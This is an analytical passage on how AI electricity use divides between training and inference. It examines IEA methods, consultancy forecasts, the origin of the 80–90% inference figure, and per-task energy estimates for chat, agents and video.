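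Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic account for 20% of the world's AI energy use and use half of that energy for inference. Inference's share of AI energy use worldwide would then be 34% if it takes 30% of the energy used by all other developers, or 74% if it takes 80%.

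## Worldwide estimates and projections

In the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh write that AI's energy consumption worldwide has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". They give no percentage, no date for the shift and no source.

### What the IEA's model counts

The statement cannot come from the model behind the agency's electricity figures, because that model does not distinguish training from inference. It starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, which the IEA takes mainly from the market-research firm IDC and compares with other analysts' data. Shipments and server lifetimes together give the number of servers in operation. The agency then estimates each server's average power draw:

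average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

A server that idles at 3.5 kilowatts, peaks at 10 and runs at 60% utilisation draws 7.4 kilowatts on average. The agency adds storage and network equipment, then multiplies the result by PUE to include cooling and other overheads. It counts an accelerator the same way whether the chip is used for training or inference. The published tables divide the results by region, type of data centre and scenario, but not between training and inference.

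Estimates of AI's total electricity use are more reliable than estimates of how it divides between training and inference. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of accelerator-equipped servers, used 155 TWh of the 2025 total, according to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, and the IEA expects them to use about 465 TWh in 2030. Their electricity use only roughly approximates AI's, since some inference runs on ordinary servers elsewhere and some accelerators run scientific simulations.

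The IEA's previous report, *Energy and AI* (2025), comes closer to separating training from inference. It describes training clusters and inference clusters side by side, but doesn't give the capacity of either. It also estimates the electricity used to train 283 large models developed since 2020. Where the power draw and length of a training run were known, the IEA multiplied them, assuming an average load of 84%. It used those results to estimate the rest. The total was about 1.7 TWh, or 0.1% of the electricity data centres used over the same years.

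The IEA's training total covers only final training runs of large models, so it does not prove that nearly all AI electricity goes to inference. Google alone used roughly 0.6–0.9 TWh for training in 2020, a third to a half of the IEA's total for all large models worldwide over about five years. The agency has no matching total for inference and acknowledges that nobody has comprehensive data on what data centres are running. Companies that rent out data centre space often cannot see what their customers do with it.

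Spencer and Singh note that no company that has published its energy use per query has said how it will divide its planned capacity between training, video, agents and other work. Their statement about a decisive shift is best read as the judgement of well-informed analysts.

### Forecasts that disagree about the present

*The future of AI workloads*, by the consultancy McKinsey, uses the firm's own model of data-centre demand to estimate that inference accounts for 20.9 GW and training for 23.1 GW in 2025. It projects 93.3 GW for inference and 62.2 GW for training by 2030. The property-services company JLL estimates in its *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* that training drove most AI work in 2025 and that inference could overtake it in 2027. The professional-services firm Deloitte expects inference to take about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026.

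| Source | Year | Inference share of AI | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Singh | by April 2026 | "decisively" larger, no number | energy | none given |
| McKinsey | 2025 | about 47% | power capacity | own demand model |
| McKinsey | 2030 | 60% | power capacity | projection from the same model |
| JLL | 2025 | less than half | workloads | own market estimate |
| JLL | 2027 | could pass half | workloads | forecast |
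| Deloitte | 2026 | about two-thirds | computation | forecast |

Forecasts disagree about whether training or inference will be larger in 2026. McKinsey has inference growing by 35% a year and training by 22%, so at steady rates the two would be equal in 2026, at about 28 GW each. JLL still has training ahead that year, while Deloitte has inference doing two-thirds of the computation. McKinsey measures capacity and Deloitte measures computation, but that difference does not easily explain the gap. For inference to do two-thirds of the computation with half of the capacity, each gigawatt of inference hardware would have to perform twice as many operations as a gigawatt of training hardware, and it usually performs fewer.

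The firms also disagree about AI's share of data-centre activity. McKinsey's figures put it at 53% of demand in 2025, while JLL puts it at about a quarter of workloads. Sites that the IEA classes as AI-focused used 32% of data-centre electricity. McKinsey's page is also inconsistent about inference in 2030, which its text puts at roughly 30–40% of all data-centre demand and its chart puts at 43%.

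McKinsey and Deloitte sell advice to companies that build, finance and use data centres, and JLL earns fees from data-centre property. All three benefit when clients expect strong growth, which is a reason for caution about their totals. It is less clear that they would gain from overstating the share of either training or inference, although McKinsey does use the split to advise on location, with inference near cities and training on large campuses.

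A higher forecast, 85% by 2028, is attributed to Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment to data centres. A search did not find the original publication, so the figure deserves little weight.

### The origin of the 80–90% figure

MIT Technology Review and a United Nations University report repeated a still higher estimate in 2025 and 2026, that inference takes 80–90% of AI computing. The range matches two 2019 estimates that Patterson and colleagues quoted in their 2021 paper on training emissions. Nvidia estimated that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work, and Amazon put it at 90% of machine-learning demand in the cloud.

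Because the figures match, these statements are the most likely origin, though some later uses of the figure may have other sources. If the figure does come from these statements, it is a poor guide to how energy is divided today. Both companies were describing demand for computing, not measured energy, and both sold products for inference. Their statements also predate ChatGPT, and Google measured inference at only about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021.

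OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of whether the range could be right today. The company used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and divided its spending about evenly between R&D and inference. If its computing divided the same way, its R&D used 5–7.5% of the world total. For inference to account for 90% worldwide, everyone else could have devoted only 3–6% of their computing to R&D. That is hard to believe because Anthropic, Google, Meta and many Chinese developers were all training large models. For inference to account for 80%, the others could have devoted about 15–17% to R&D, which is possible if most of the world's accelerators belong to companies that run models but seldom train them.

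### Why forecasters expect inference to grow

The simplest reason is that more people are using AI. In its 2026 report, the IEA notes that major model providers reported that their active users had tripled and their revenue had grown fivefold over the previous year. The kind of use is changing too. Reasoning models may use thousands of tokens on a short answer or try several solutions to the same problem, and agents can run for hours unattended.

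The table gives the IEA's figures for different tasks, along with two that companies have published. The agency's own figures cover only the GPUs.

| Task | Watt-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer, model with 70 billion parameters | 0.05 | Spencer and Singh |
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini | 0.24 | Google, cited by Spencer and Singh |
| Text answer, large mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 | Spencer and Singh |
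| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | OpenAI, cited by Spencer and Singh |
| One image | 1.7 | IEA, 2025 tests |
| Single reasoning answer, or agent without reasoning | 1.1 to 7.6 | Spencer and Singh |
| Agent with reasoning | 50 | Spencer and Singh |
| Six-second, low-quality video | 115 | IEA, 2025 tests |

An agent that reasons uses about 1,000 times as much energy as the smallest text answer in the table. Ritchie notes that GPUs may account for only half of a data centre's electricity, and so doubles the agent figure to 100 watt-hours. The IEA based its estimate on a 70-billion-parameter model, assumed four to six successive calls per task, and scaled up the energy according to the number of tokens. It did not measure a commercial agent. Longer tasks would use more, and a well-run commercial service might use much less for the same task.

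Estimates of the energy used per answer depend heavily on test conditions. In its 2025 report, the IEA found that a model with 70 billion parameters used about 5 watt-hours for a text answer. A year later, the figure for a model of the same size was 0.05 watt-hours, a hundredth as much. The second figure comes from a different set of standardised tests, so technical progress probably explains only part of the difference.

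The IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google reported a 33-fold reduction for Gemini prompts over the twelve months to May 2025. Better chips improve performance per watt by 30–40% a year. The rest of the reduction comes from smaller models and better software.

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold and the mix of tasks stayed the same, people would have had to run fifteen times as many tasks for inference to use 50% more electricity. With three times as many users, each would have had to run five times as many tasks. It is more likely that the mix shifted towards tasks that use more energy, or that training accounted for a good part of the increase.

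The International Energy Agency (IEA) slide presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (June 2026) points out that today's data-centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Investment and projected electricity use are much too high for simple text alone, so the IEA infers that demand from agents and other new uses will surge. It projects total electricity use from expected server shipments, then explains what the servers will do. If developers use more of those servers for research than the IEA expects, the projected total could still be right while the projected share for inference is too high.

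Efficiency gains may also hold down inference's share, because several of the software improvements apply mainly to running a finished model. Developers also keep buying more computing for research. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose by about 40% in 2025, and McKinsey expects training capacity worldwide to grow 2.7-fold by 2030 even as inference overtakes it. Applying McKinsey's 2030 shares to the IEA's 465 TWh would give 279 TWh for inference and 186 TWh for training, and the training figure alone would exceed the electricity used by all AI-focused data centres in 2025.

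Hardware designed for inference will not necessarily draw less power. Deloitte describes a recent product built for the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. It needs 370 kilowatts per rack, almost three times the power density of the same supplier's training version.

### What chat leaves unexplained

Spencer and Singh estimate how much electricity ordinary chat could use. They assume 10 billion queries a day, which is about the number of internet searches worldwide and four times the number of prompts ChatGPT received daily in mid-2025. They also assume that each query uses 1 watt-hour, about three times the companies' figures, to allow for some heavier requests. The total is 10 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 3.6 TWh a year. This is less than 1% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 and, by Ritchie's calculation, about 2% of the 155 TWh used at AI-focused sites.

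The same gap appears at OpenAI. At 0.34 watt-hours each, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts would use 0.3 TWh a year, while OpenAI as a whole would have used roughly 10 TWh in 2025 if its data centres ran at full power. Even at 1 watt-hour per prompt, chat would account for less than a tenth of OpenAI's total. About half of OpenAI's computing budget went to inference, so R&D cannot explain the whole gap. Much of the inference must have gone to heavier requests, software built on OpenAI's models or video, unless a large part of the capacity stood idle.

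Counting chips gives a similar answer for the world. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 include roughly 16 million H100 equivalents. If half of them ran inference on models with 200 billion active parameters, and each chip delivered a tenth of its peak speed, or 10^14 FLOP per second, each would process 250 tokens a second. Together they would process about 170 trillion tokens a day. Ten billion queries of 1,000 tokens each would need 10 trillion tokens, or 6% of that daily total.

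This calculation assumes that half of the chips run inference, so it is not evidence about the split. If a quarter did, chat would take up 12% of the inference chips. The chips' speed affects the result more. If they ran at 1% of their peak speed, chat would take up over half of the inference chips, but each query would use about 16 watt-hours, roughly fifty times what the companies report.

Agents could account for much of the gap if enough people used them heavily. In Ritchie's example, a person gives an agent 24 tasks in a working day, which uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours at 100 watt-hours per task. Ten million people doing this every day of the year would use about 9 TWh, and 100 million would use 88 TWh. Heavy use of video generation could have a similar effect. At 230 watt-hours per clip, twice the IEA's GPU figure, 100 million short clips a day would use about 8 TWh a year.

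Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI built into other services, such as summaries in search results, social-media feeds, advertising, translation and office software. People may use these many times a day without thinking of them as AI queries. Almost all of this work is inference, similar to the work that dominated Google's and Meta's machine learning before ChatGPT.

Ritchie gives training a smaller role, because even the largest reported training runs used less than 1 TWh. But final training runs are a small part of R&D compute at the developers whose accounts are known. If all R&D used half of the electricity at AI-focused data centres, it would account for about 78 TWh of the roughly 151 TWh not explained by chat.
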